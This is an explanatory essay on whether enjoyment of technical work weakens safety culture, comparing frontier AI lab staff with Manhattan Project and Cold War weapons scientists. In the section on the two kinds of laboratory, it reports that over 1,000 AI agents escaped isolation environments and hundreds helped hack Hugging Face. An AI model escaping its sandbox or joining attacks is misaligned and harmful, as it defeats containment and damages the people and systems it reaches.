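# How the pleasure of technical work shapes safety culture in frontier AI labs

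## What is the claim, and why compare AI labs with nuclear weapons laboratories?

Scientists and engineers sometimes enjoy building things that they, or the people around them, think could cause a catastrophe. Many of the physicists who designed American nuclear weapons told interviewers how much they liked the work. At the companies that train the most capable AI models, as at the weapons laboratories, the question is whether enjoying the work changes how people judge its dangers and what they report when they see one.

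Many people at these companies are worried about what they are making. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Many AI researchers, though not all, share some version of that concern, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry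 slowdown on the day the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday.

Pleasure in the work is one possible reason the staff stay, but none of this shows that they enjoy it or that enjoyment keeps them there. People also stay in frightening jobs for the salary, or because they expect someone less careful to replace them.

### Technical pleasure

Technical pleasure is the enjoyment of solving a technical problem for its own sake, apart from pay, status or the use of the result. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, described solutions that give this pleasure as "technically sweet".

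In a real career, motives are mixed. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson began studying American weapons scientists in 1984 (Dreifus 2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*). MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) reports that the scientists in his book *Nuclear Rites* cared less about politics than about meeting technical challenges. One of them called the laboratory's equipment "the ultimate toy shop", which is close to pure technical pleasure. But Gusterson also pointed to working conditions. He told MIT News in 1996 (*Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*) that the scientists had escaped the low pay, grant proposals and tenure battles of a university, and the narrower research freedom of industry. Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, had the impression that most employees needed work and took a job at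 good pay, according to a passage of *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation.

The end of US nuclear testing in 1992 partly separates these motives, because the weapons designers lost their central experiment but kept their funding. According to Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, written for the Institute for Advanced Study, a laboratory director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests in return for the same resources as before, and the programme that followed began at $4.5 billion a year. Yet Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in 2008 that the end of testing caused the scientists "some pain" and some bitterness. Lost income is a poor explanation for this reaction. Lost status is a better one, since designers had competed for places on the test schedule. Some also sincerely worried that ageing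 weapons might fail. The episode therefore weakens the case that pay was the designers' only motive, but it doesn't prove that pleasure was one.

### Safety culture

An expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 summary report on the international meeting that reviewed that year's Chernobyl reactor accident. Other writers on nuclear safety adopted the term before anyone had defined it exactly. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), often cited as INSAG-4, the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". ICRPaedia's glossary entry *Safety culture* (2019) gives a later IAEA wording, taken from a 2016 document, that covers protection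 and safety in general and not only nuclear plants.

The definition requires managers to provide a framework that includes clear responsibilities, enough staff to avoid undue haste, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. It also requires individuals to respond to that framework with a questioning attitude, because good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. The 1991 text says that safety overrides production and project schedules when they conflict. The text anticipates that every organisation will say it already does all this, so it includes questions for organisations to examine themselves.

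The pleasure of technical work could affect safety by shaping what people pay attention to. An absorbing problem can leave them with less time and curiosity for hazards. The pleasure could also help, since a person who loves knowing how a system works may enjoy finding out how it fails.

Applying the term "safety culture" to weapons work is complicated, because a laboratory can handle plutonium with great care and still produce a device that destroys a city. Whether the work is done safely and whether the device should be built are separate questions, and enjoyment of the work might affect people's judgement of either one. The two questions are less separate in AI, because a model may do harm while its developers are still testing it.

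### The two kinds of laboratory

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its staff do capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and safety work, which makes them less dangerous, and the two overlap. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A model can be dangerous even if it stays inside the company. NPR reported that over several months of 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision) escaped environments meant to isolate them, and hundreds helped hack the software platform Hugging Face.

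The US weapons laboratories design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, developed the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory, and Sandia provides engineering support. Separate plants manufactured the weapons. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson argues that Livermore mainly produced nuclear tests until 1992. He told Caldicott that by the late 1980s the country was running about eighteen tests a year, at up to $50 million each.

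### The claim as a chain

The argument that technical pleasure weakens safety culture has six steps, and evidence can support or undermine each of them separately.

1. People join a laboratory, and stay, partly because they enjoy its problems. If nearly all of them came for the salary, as King thought, the argument fails here.
2. The problems take up attention that people might otherwise have given to consequences. In the last weeks before a test, designers worked seventy or even eighty hours a week, and Gusterson heard of some who slept on cots in their offices. Most of those he talked to mentioned the human impact of their bombs only in passing.
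3. Shared enjoyment and secrecy bind colleagues into a group. Test teams grew close, and the rules left them few outsiders to talk to. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.
4. The group supplies its members with justifications. Many weapons scientists were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. One told Gusterson that conventional weapons were the immoral ones to work on.
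5. Members judge the risk to be smaller, or more acceptable, than they would have judged it on the same evidence without the enjoyment and the group.
6. Warnings fail. Someone never forms the worry, or forms it and keeps quiet, or speaks up and gets no hearing.

The shift in risk judgement is the hardest of these to establish. Showing it requires some idea of how the same people would have judged the risk if they hadn't enjoyed the work, and someone who enjoys the work can still make an unbiased low estimate of danger. The designers who said that nobody would use their weapons have so far been right about every weapon built since 1945, but that doesn't show they had good grounds for saying so.

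Warnings also fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. Legal protection may help an employee who is afraid to speak, and an outside authority may help one whose managers will not listen. Neither helps an employee to whom the worry never occurred. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at Livermore, was the laboratory's only public dissenter on the need for nuclear testing, and in 1993 the US energy secretary invited him to argue his case against the laboratory directors. The AI employees in Mills's account are plainly worried, and several feel that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, the main problem at their companies is getting executives to listen.

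The argument depends on all six steps being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 26 per cent chance. But a false step would not make a laboratory safe, because commercial pressure or fear of dismissal can stop a warning even where nobody enjoys the work.

### Why the nuclear case

Weapons laboratories are a practical comparison because so much evidence about them exists. Their scientists wrote memoirs, governments opened archives, and anthropologists spent years among the scientists. Gusterson lived in the laboratory towns for two years, sharing three houses with people who worked at the laboratories. He went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and sports teams. He recorded more than 100 interviews about the scientists' lives and ethics, and the joys and frustrations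 of their work, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. Nobody has published anything comparable on a frontier AI lab.

Gusterson had no security clearance and could enter little of the laboratory beyond the cafeteria, he said in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post. He knew the scientists' homes and histories well, but he had to rely on their accounts of what happened when someone raised a hazard in a design meeting, and that gap matters here. He came to the subject as an antinuclear activist and grew to like the scientists. The reviewer in MIT Technology Review considered his sympathy a strength of the book, but thought the academic theories he drew on made him too reluctant to judge the scientists' actions.

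The second reason is that people in AI make the comparison themselves. After the film *Oppenheimer*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discussed it in *AI researchers' challenges*, published in the newsletter Interconnects. He noted that many Manhattan Project scientists remembered it as "the best time of their lives". He attributed this to a clear purpose rather than technical pleasure, suggesting that people love work when they can see clearly what it is for and where it is likely to lead. He thought AI was far from offering that. If he is right, a good deal of the happiness at wartime Los Alamos came from the purpose the war gave the work.

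Officials use the comparison for other purposes. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", one of several examples that Gibbons (2026) collects in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. They are comparing the technologies, or the race between states. Comparing the two workforces is narrower and does not depend on AI being like a bomb.

Still, the differences are considerable. AI developed in private companies, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising, as the historian Adam Tooze points out in his Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's 'Manhattan Project'", 2026). Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI is general-purpose and spread across many firms. Companies also release it to the public, unlike nuclear warheads. The bomb was a definite goal, whereas Lambert finds the end goals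 of AI amorphous. Weapons scientists mostly did not fear what they made, but many AI researchers say they do.

### Selection and socialization

That absence of fear at Livermore could have come from selection, meaning who joined and who stayed, or from socialization, meaning that belonging to the group changed people's beliefs, feelings and vocabulary. Either can produce a laboratory of people who love the work and worry little about it, and a researcher cannot distinguish the two from a single round of interviews.

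Selection can lower the share of worried people in a laboratory even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 staff are worried. If 20 of them resign, the worried share of those who remain falls from 40 per cent to 25. Gusterson describes a real departure of this kind in his comparison of three scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One described the blast as "interesting" and a spectacular result. Another felt a heaviness that led to lasting misgivings. The third had crouched in terror and wet himself. He eventually stopped working on weapons, so a later survey of weapons designers would have missed him.

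Gusterson put more weight on socialization. In a passage that the Los Alamos Study Group quotes, he wrote that the laboratory turns newcomers into weapons scientists and in doing so "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". Nuclear tests were part of the process. Young designers served an apprenticeship that ended with a test of their own, and people "were tested as much as weapons", he wrote in the essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. The scientists' politics offer some support for his view. He had expected Reagan Republicans but also found Democrats, including people who had marched against the Vietnam War, so the laboratory was not simply recruiting hawks. It may still have been recruiting people who were unusually keen on physics or unusually calm about explosions, since their politics would not be evidence of either.

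To separate the two, a researcher would have to question people before they joined and again some years later, and compare them with people who turned down the same job. Life-history interviews are a weak substitute, because a scientist who explains in 1988 why he came to Livermore in 1965 has by then spent two decades among colleagues who have their own ways of answering that question.

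## What did the Manhattan Project show about fascination and moral choice?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 American intelligence had learned that the German effort had failed, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. This removed the reason many had given for the work, yet work at Los Alamos sped up. Some of those who stayed later said that they had been too absorbed to reconsider. Oppenheimer's remark about technical sweetness is the best-known version of that explanation, although he was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb.

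### Oppenheimer's remark

Oppenheimer made the remark on 13 April 1954, at a hearing on whether he was a security risk. Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), gives the context. One allegation was that he had held back the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists he chaired, had advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to develop it, partly on ethical grounds. The design at the time, known as the Super, was going badly. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work in early 1951, and Oppenheimer was explaining why the committee's opposition then faded.

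Oppenheimer told the board that, in his judgement, people who see something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and that they argue about what to do with it only once they have had their "technical success". He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. He thought nobody had opposed making it, and the debates were about what to do with it afterwards. He could not imagine the committee's 1949 report having the same tone if its members had known then what they learned by early 1951.

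Writers often cut Oppenheimer's sentence after "do it". Y Cooper does this in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, and notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has also invoked the line. The cut removes Oppenheimer's claim that scientists argue about consequences too late to affect whether the thing gets built, and makes him seem to say that they ignore consequences altogether. Others quote the whole sentence without saying that he was talking about the hydrogen bomb. *Week of the Bomb* (2019), a blog's collection of quotations, prints it between memories of wartime Los Alamos, so it reads like another of them.

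It is less clear that sweetness changed the committee's mind. The physicist John Wheeler, whose group did calculations for the new design, described the meeting in Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952*. He put computer output on the blackboard that showed the fusion burn moving forward. By his account, Oppenheimer then stopped thinking the hydrogen bomb was impossible and called it technically sweet. That would be an ordinary change of mind about whether the bomb could work. But Oppenheimer gave the board a different account of 1949: "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

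He also gave a strategic reason. He testified that if the committee had had the later technical knowledge, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going "ahead full steam". If American scientists could find a workable design, Soviet scientists probably could too, so the discovery made the bomb look harder to prevent as well as more attractive.

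The timing is also evidence against the idea that technical sweetness led the committee to stop raising moral objections. Oppenheimer testified that every later report on the hydrogen bomb left out the moral and political issues the committee had raised in 1949. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, a year before the new design. The committee therefore dropped the ethical question while the bomb still had serious technical problems, and Truman's order explains its silence better than the appeal of the later design does.

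### The farewell speech

Oppenheimer had given a grander explanation on 2 November 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima, when he spoke to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. He had just resigned as director. In the speech, reprinted as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he listed the reasons people had given for joining the project. They had feared a German bomb, though that fear "wore off a little" once victory was certain. Some had joined out of curiosity and others out of a sense of adventure, "and rightly so" in both cases. Some had argued that the world ought to know what was possible, and some that the United States was the safest place to develop the bomb. He believed all these reasons and thought he had given each one himself at some point.

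But the real reason, he said, was that the work was "an organic necessity". Scientists cannot stop such a thing, he argued, because they believe that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the power that follows. As in the 1954 testimony, the scientist goes ahead, but here the motive is loyalty to knowledge, and the speech does not suggest that an elegant solution is a temptation.

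The appeal to knowledge fits the bomb rather badly. Oppenheimer himself told the same audience that the project had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he doubted any of them had learned very much from it in a deep sense. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that looking for the deep secrets of nature takes a different attitude from producing a mechanism that works. He thought Oppenheimer had changed completely to suit the new task. If so, the satisfaction at Los Alamos came largely from making a difficult device work, and calling this "finding out how the world works" made it sound more respectable.

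One advantage of Oppenheimer's speech as evidence of motive is that he gave it early. But he was speaking to people whose work had just destroyed two cities, and he had reasons to give them an honourable account of it. He warned them to worry that "what people say of their motives is not adequate".

### Rotblat's departure

Oppenheimer was wrong to say that nobody had opposed making the atomic bomb. The physicist Lise Meitner refused to join the project, as Cooper notes, and Joseph Rotblat left it.

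Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with James Chadwick's British team. His 1985 memoir, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, remarked there, he wrote, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. They were then America's allies, and Rotblat was shocked. He also talked with Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

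Security officers had a thick file on Joseph Rotblat and alleged that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that conversations in the file were invented, but the chief of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving the project. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

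Rotblat wanted to know why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave as he had. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity", the urge to find out whether the calculations would come true. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, the order Oppenheimer described. Others would wait until peace, because the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In a later remark that Cooper quotes, Rotblat compared the work to an addiction, in which people go on for the sake of producing the gadget and find a justification once they have it.

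This ranking puts curiosity first, but it covers only the scientists who Rotblat thought had a social conscience, a group he considered a minority. Most of his colleagues, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how their work would be used. If he was right, fascination explains only why some of the worried minority stayed. He gave no numbers and drew partly on conversations held long after the war.

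Rotblat's account of himself has problems too. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the project pushed him out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists who wanted to visit their former chief, a known Communist, in Paris. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Rotblat had cautioned in 1985 that he was leaving out personal elements, and that this did not make them unimportant. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that some of his papers are inconsistent with parts of his story. But Rotblat kept to his central point, that the news about Germany had made him decide to leave, and repeated it late in life in e-mails to a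 writer for The New York Review of Books.

Even by his own account, Joseph Rotblat did not leave promptly. In a 1998 interview, which a reader quotes below Wellerstein's article, he said he realised that Germany was unlikely to manage anything similar in time when he saw the scale of the American effort. He stayed unhappily for most of the year anyway, in case the Germans found a shortcut. He also had doubts before he arrived, which made the one man who left unusual from the start. He told the National Security Archive that he had thought of an atomic bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind, because he believed scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. His case shows that leaving was possible, but not whether the work dulled the consciences of people who came without such doubts.

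### "You stop thinking"

The physicist Robert Wilson stayed on the Manhattan Project after Germany was defeated. He later told the makers of *The Day After Trinity* that, given everything he believed before, during and after the war, he could not understand why he had not walked away. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said, and he compared himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing. He worked at weekends and nearly every night until he was ready to drop. Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist on the project and J. Robert Oppenheimer's brother, said that most of the fervour for the bomb had come from opposition to fascism and been directed at Germany, yet nobody slowed down when Germany surrendered. He did not think the war with Japan was the reason. "The machinery had caught us in its trap", he said, and they were anxious to see the bomb work.

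Richard Feynman, then in his twenties and in charge of a computing group, put more weight on pleasure. In a 1975 talk published as *Los Alamos From Below*, he recalled the parties after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. He sat on a jeep and beat drums, while Wilson moped and told him that they had made a terrible thing. Feynman explained the difference by saying that people start for a good reason and then work very hard at something, and "it's a pleasure, it's excitement. And you stop thinking". In 1981 he added that when Germany was defeated he had not once thought about whether to go on, and he said it was immoral of him not to remember his original reason.

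This is very direct testimony that work can crowd out moral thought, but the two men describe different causes. Wilson says he kept going because of exhaustion, momentum and patriotism. Overwork can leave a person no time to reflect even if the work is miserable. Feynman also had more than the work on his mind, since his wife died in Albuquerque during the last weeks of calculation before the test.

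Some people at Los Alamos did consider the moral question, at least for an evening. Wilson himself called a meeting there on "The Impact of the Gadget on Civilization", the gadget being the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of it but came anyway, along with about thirty to fifty others. They discussed whether the work was morally wrong and whether they should continue. Oppenheimer, whom they admired as director, argued that the world ought to know about the bomb while it was setting up the United Nations, since the alternative was a secret weapon. By Wilson's account, this persuaded everyone, and they went back to work as hard as they could. Some staff also still thought about physical danger before the test, speculating about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

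All these memories come from people who knew about Hiroshima and the arms race that followed. Feynman was speaking thirty years after the event, and Rotblat was writing after forty. Historians usually suspect that people make themselves look better in late memoirs. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), Michael Nielsen makes the related point that justifications people now offer for the project, such as the success of nuclear deterrence, seem to have played little part in most participants' early thinking. Confessions can also mislead, because a man who regrets his part in the bomb may find it easier to believe that he stopped thinking than that he thought about it and carried on. Letters and diaries from the summer of 1945 would be better evidence of what people were thinking.

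### Chicago and Los Alamos

If absorbing work crowds out moral thought, scientists with less to do should raise more moral questions. The Manhattan Project had such a group at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. The laboratory's great achievement, the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, came on 2 December 1942. Nagamiya (2026) recounts in *The Atomic Bomb* that the main effort then moved to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Los Alamos. Los Alamos still had its hardest problems ahead. In April 1944, Emilio Segrè's group reported that reactor-made plutonium would start its chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb, so Los Alamos had to change designs.

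The political scientist John Mark Hansen writes in The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* that the scientists left in Chicago "had time". They used it to try to shape decisions about the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government, in the Franck Report, to demonstrate the bomb before any use against Japan, and warned of an arms race. In July Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American programme by persuading Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939, drafted a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed it, asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms. Scientists at Los Alamos made no comparable appeal before Hiroshima.

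The contrast is better evidence than any memoir because people recorded it at the time. Both laboratories also worked for the same project, in the same war and under the same army, so none of these alone can explain the difference.

But Chicago and Los Alamos also differed in other ways. Franck had served in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and came to regret it deeply. Several other senior scientists in Chicago had fled Europe, and Hansen thinks their experiences there had made them alert to the moral side of science. Los Alamos had refugees too, but the average age of its staff was 29, according to the narrator of *The Day After Trinity*. Many of the young staff had gone there before finishing their training, and would have found it harder to write to a president than an older scientist with a reputation would.

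Leadership also differed, in that some of the most eminent people in Chicago led the protest, while Oppenheimer, the most eminent person at Los Alamos, had tried to stop Wilson's meeting. Szilard sent his petition to Los Alamos through Teller, who did not circulate it and later said that Oppenheimer had persuaded him not to. Most people there therefore never had the chance to sign, so we can infer little from the missing signatures about how many of them were troubled.

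What the scientists knew is harder to compare. According to Groves's biographer Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves tried to limit the spread of the news that Germany had no serious bomb project, to keep the scientists working. It is unclear how many people at Los Alamos knew before the spring. Continuing to work through the winter of 1944 was not a sign of moral inattention in anyone who hadn't heard the news.

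The Franck Report and the Chicago scientists' petition were about using the bomb, and neither called for Los Alamos to stop building it. Glenn Seaborg, a member of Franck's committee, still defended the decision to develop it when he spoke to the Academy of Achievement. He said young critics had not lived through the time when scientists thought they were losing the race with Hitler. The Chicago scientists followed the same sequence Oppenheimer described in 1954, with technical success first and argument afterwards, but they reached the argument sooner than Los Alamos did, having had their success in 1942.

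The staff at Los Alamos had solved their main problem by August 1945. Bethe recalled in the second part of *The Day After Trinity* that they first felt fulfilment, and then asked what they had done. Within weeks they had formed the association that Oppenheimer addressed in November. They were largely the same people as before, but now they argued about the bomb. Their lighter workload was only one of the changes. They had also learned what the bomb did to a city, and the government had told the public that it existed.

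Comparing the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories gives fair evidence that scientists raise moral questions more readily when their own part of the work is done. The evidence that enjoying the work discourages such questions is much weaker, because the scientists in Chicago had more time than those at Los Alamos, but there is no reason to think they loved physics less.

### War, secrecy, divided tasks and deference

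The war explains well why people joined. Wilson remembered a "patriotic fever" in which one would have done anything to get on with it. The war explains less well why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, if Frank Oppenheimer was right that they were not thinking about Japan. But some of Rotblat's colleagues did cite the lives that a quick end to the Pacific war would save, and Françoise Ulam, whose husband Stan worked on the bomb, wanted the test to succeed for the same reason. Feynman had enjoyed Los Alamos enormously, but enjoyment alone did not keep him there. He left for Cornell University soon after the war ended, although by then the problem was solved.

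Another possibility is that most people saw only a small piece of the work and never had to think about the whole. This was often true at Oak Ridge. Feynman said the lower ranks there had no idea what they were making. The army also sent clever high-school graduates to his computing group at Los Alamos to punch numbers into cards, without telling them what the numbers meant. They completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from security for Feynman to tell them. Thrilled to learn that they were fighting a war, they began working at night, invented better methods, and completed nine problems in the next three months.

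That is nine times the earlier rate. Feynman gave all the credit to the explanation, which was probably too much, because the group had also learned to run two or three problems at once and had a new supervisor. Feynman had taken over from Stanley Frankel, who had become so fond of the machines that he neglected the group to make one of them print tables of arctangents. In Frankel's case, technical pleasure slowed work on the bomb. Ignorance cannot explain why these young men worked on the bomb so willingly, because they worked harder once they knew what they were working on. Their excitement came from the purpose at least as much as from the puzzle, which fits Lambert's explanation of why people were happy at Los Alamos.

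Secrecy had a more direct effect. Wilson said he did not know of anyone who had left Los Alamos or even suggested leaving, though he allowed that there might have been someone. Rotblat had left five months before the German surrender, and security officers had threatened him with arrest if he told his colleagues why, according to The New York Review of Books. Leaving was "not in the air" partly because the army was hiding this precedent, which Wilson would not have discovered even with more free time.

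Deference to government is the rival explanation that fits the most evidence. It accounts for both the untroubled majority Rotblat described and the General Advisory Committee's silence on ethics after Truman had decided. Feynman learned a justification for it from the mathematician John von Neumann, who told him on Sunday walks in the canyons that he did not have to be responsible for the world he was in. Feynman said the resulting "social irresponsibility" had made him a happy man ever since. Deference and absorption may well reinforce each other, since someone who leaves the moral question to the president has more attention left for the physics. Truman encouraged this deference. According to The Atlantic, when Oppenheimer told Truman after the war that he had blood on his own hands, Truman reminded him that the decision to drop the bombs had been the president's.

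## How did weapons laboratories turn enjoyment of the work into a group identity?

At wartime Los Alamos, a common enemy and an urgent deadline held people together for little more than two years. The Cold War laboratories had to keep their scientists much longer. The anthropologist Laura McNamara notes in *Representing Time* (2002) that it was not unusual for someone at Los Alamos to spend thirty years on weapons. Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996), about Livermore, is the fullest account of how a newcomer became a weapons scientist. He describes people who arrive liking physics and become a group through the laboratory's secrecy, apprenticeship and nuclear tests.

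### Gusterson's fieldwork

Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student. He could not watch the scientists at work, so he collected their life histories. In *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, a public talk, he recalls that he knew one person when he arrived, the son of a weapons designer. The father spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story, then gave him the names of five colleagues. They referred him to others, and soon dozens of scientists were willing to talk. He met more through housemates, teammates and churches.

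Recruiting interviewees by referral makes sense in a secretive town, because a colleague's recommendation reassures people. But referrals follow friendships, so they can miss loners, people on bad terms with their colleagues, and people who have left. Gusterson's figures are therefore not estimates for the whole laboratory. More of the scientists he got to know were liberal than conservative, and about 70 per cent of those he talked to were active Christians (he has also said three-quarters). He met many of them in church, which would raise the share of Christians.

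The interviews are useful evidence of what the work meant to the people who did it and of the routines through which newcomers learned it, but they can't show how common a belief was or whether the laboratory caused it. Gusterson's book ends with fourteen pages of responses from nine of his subjects, including laboratory workers, church leaders and antinuclear activists, according to a review also titled *Nuclear Rites* (Yee, 1998). The subjects can catch a misquotation or a false picture of the town, but they are less able to correct a theory about their unconscious motives.

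### Who joined, and why

Some of the liberals at Livermore had been active in the civil rights movement, gave money to environmental causes and supported women's rights. Gusterson told Dreifus that Los Alamos was somewhat more Republican. Most of the Christians belonged to mainstream denominations such as the Catholics, Methodists and Episcopalians, and he also met Jews, Mormons and a few Buddhists.

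When Gusterson asked the weapons scientists why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, where nobody had to wear a tie, and about the teamwork, the supercomputers and the latest lasers. They seldom mentioned politics or said they had wanted to design nuclear weapons. A university professor who had trained several of them told Gusterson that his kinder, gentler students went to the weapons laboratories, while the cut-throat ones became professors. If this one professor's impression was right, the laboratories were selecting people who would fit easily into a team.

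Some people joined for other reasons. The designer who gave Gusterson his first interview had escaped from North Korea as a young man and wanted to help fight communism. A former Vietnam War protester had finished graduate school when physics jobs were scarce. A Japanese-American warhead designer, whom Gusterson calls Sylvia, had an aunt who witnessed the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered radiation sickness. According to a McMaster University course page that summarises Gusterson's research, Sylvia found the work interesting but thought she had joined because big weapons frightened her and she wanted to see for herself what was going on.

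These people arrived mostly with a liking for physics, good equipment and pleasant colleagues. Few could have already loved warhead design, because the details were secret and no university taught them. Yet the designers Gusterson knew found it "deeply fascinating" to work out how to get a bigger explosion from less plutonium. Selection can explain why a laboratory is full of people who enjoy hard puzzles, but their attachment to warhead design must have developed after they joined.

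### Clearance and secrecy

New staff at Los Alamos and Sandia usually received a "Q" clearance, which gave access to secret weapons data, within six months of being hired. *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), by the political scientist Debra Rosenthal, describes the system, and the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* reprints passages from the book. Gusterson treated the clearance as a rite of passage, which in anthropology means a ceremony that moves a person from one social position to another. Investigators looked into each newcomer's life, and newcomers who passed could enter places closed to most physicists.

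He called secrecy "an anvil" on which the laboratory forged its new scientists' identity. By his account, secrecy set them apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite and taught them loyalty. It also placed them under a vague surveillance, and some began to monitor themselves, for example by staying away from peace activists' meetings.

Secrecy was often just a nuisance in daily life. A man at Sandia complained to Rosenthal that he had to carry a bundle of papers under his arm when he went to the bathroom. Closing a safe and leaving the dial on the last number of the combination was an infraction, and a Sandia employee could lose their job after three infractions. Gusterson acknowledged that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them very differently, so the clearance probably meant much more to some people than to others.

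Secrecy had its clearest effect at home. Gusterson told Caldicott that wives had described themselves to him as "science widows" because their husbands were often travelling or at the laboratory, and were preoccupied with something they could not discuss. He found emotional distance in many of the marriages, though he thought the physicist's temperament contributed to it. Designers could share the details of a triumph or a worry at work only with colleagues who had the right clearance. This would bind them to their colleagues even if they disliked the work.

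Secrecy also made leaving harder. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public CV, and some academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people who did secret research. "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave," one man told Rosenthal. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. A long career at a weapons laboratory is therefore weak evidence that someone loved the work.

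The isolation may have affected the quality of the work as well. A young designer at Los Alamos complained to Rosenthal that nobody outside reviewed his group's research, so people could do "very bad technical work" without anyone finding out. He was disgruntled and hoped to leave, and he overlooked some checks. Pentagon committees reviewed proposed designs, and a nuclear test could expose a bad one. But neither would help much with a hazard that the test wasn't meant to examine.

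### Apprenticeship and the nuclear test

Newcomers learned weapons design from experienced designers, who competed to get their ideas tested. Once a design was on the schedule, a team of physicists, engineers, materials experts, machinists and technicians had to build it. McNamara found that by the end of the Cold War this took six months to five years. The team put the device into a deep hole in the Nevada desert along with a canister of instruments, which had a fraction of a second to record the explosion before it destroyed them. Workers filled in the hole, and the designers withdrew to a control room, where they saw only a flickering on the oscilloscopes. Within a few hours the ground usually collapsed into an enormous crater.

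Gusterson argues that a nuclear test, which the laboratory ran as an experiment, was also an initiation for young designers. It followed a long ordeal and took place in front of the people whose respect mattered most to them. The result was hard to dispute because the bomb either released the energy the designer had predicted or did not.

McNamara describes a similar process at Los Alamos. Novices who worked on tests learned technical skills along with the intuitions and language of the older staff, and gradually came to see themselves as members of an elite. The experienced staff used the same tests to show that they were still skilled. Her support for Gusterson is useful because she did her own fieldwork at a different laboratory, but she cites his book, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

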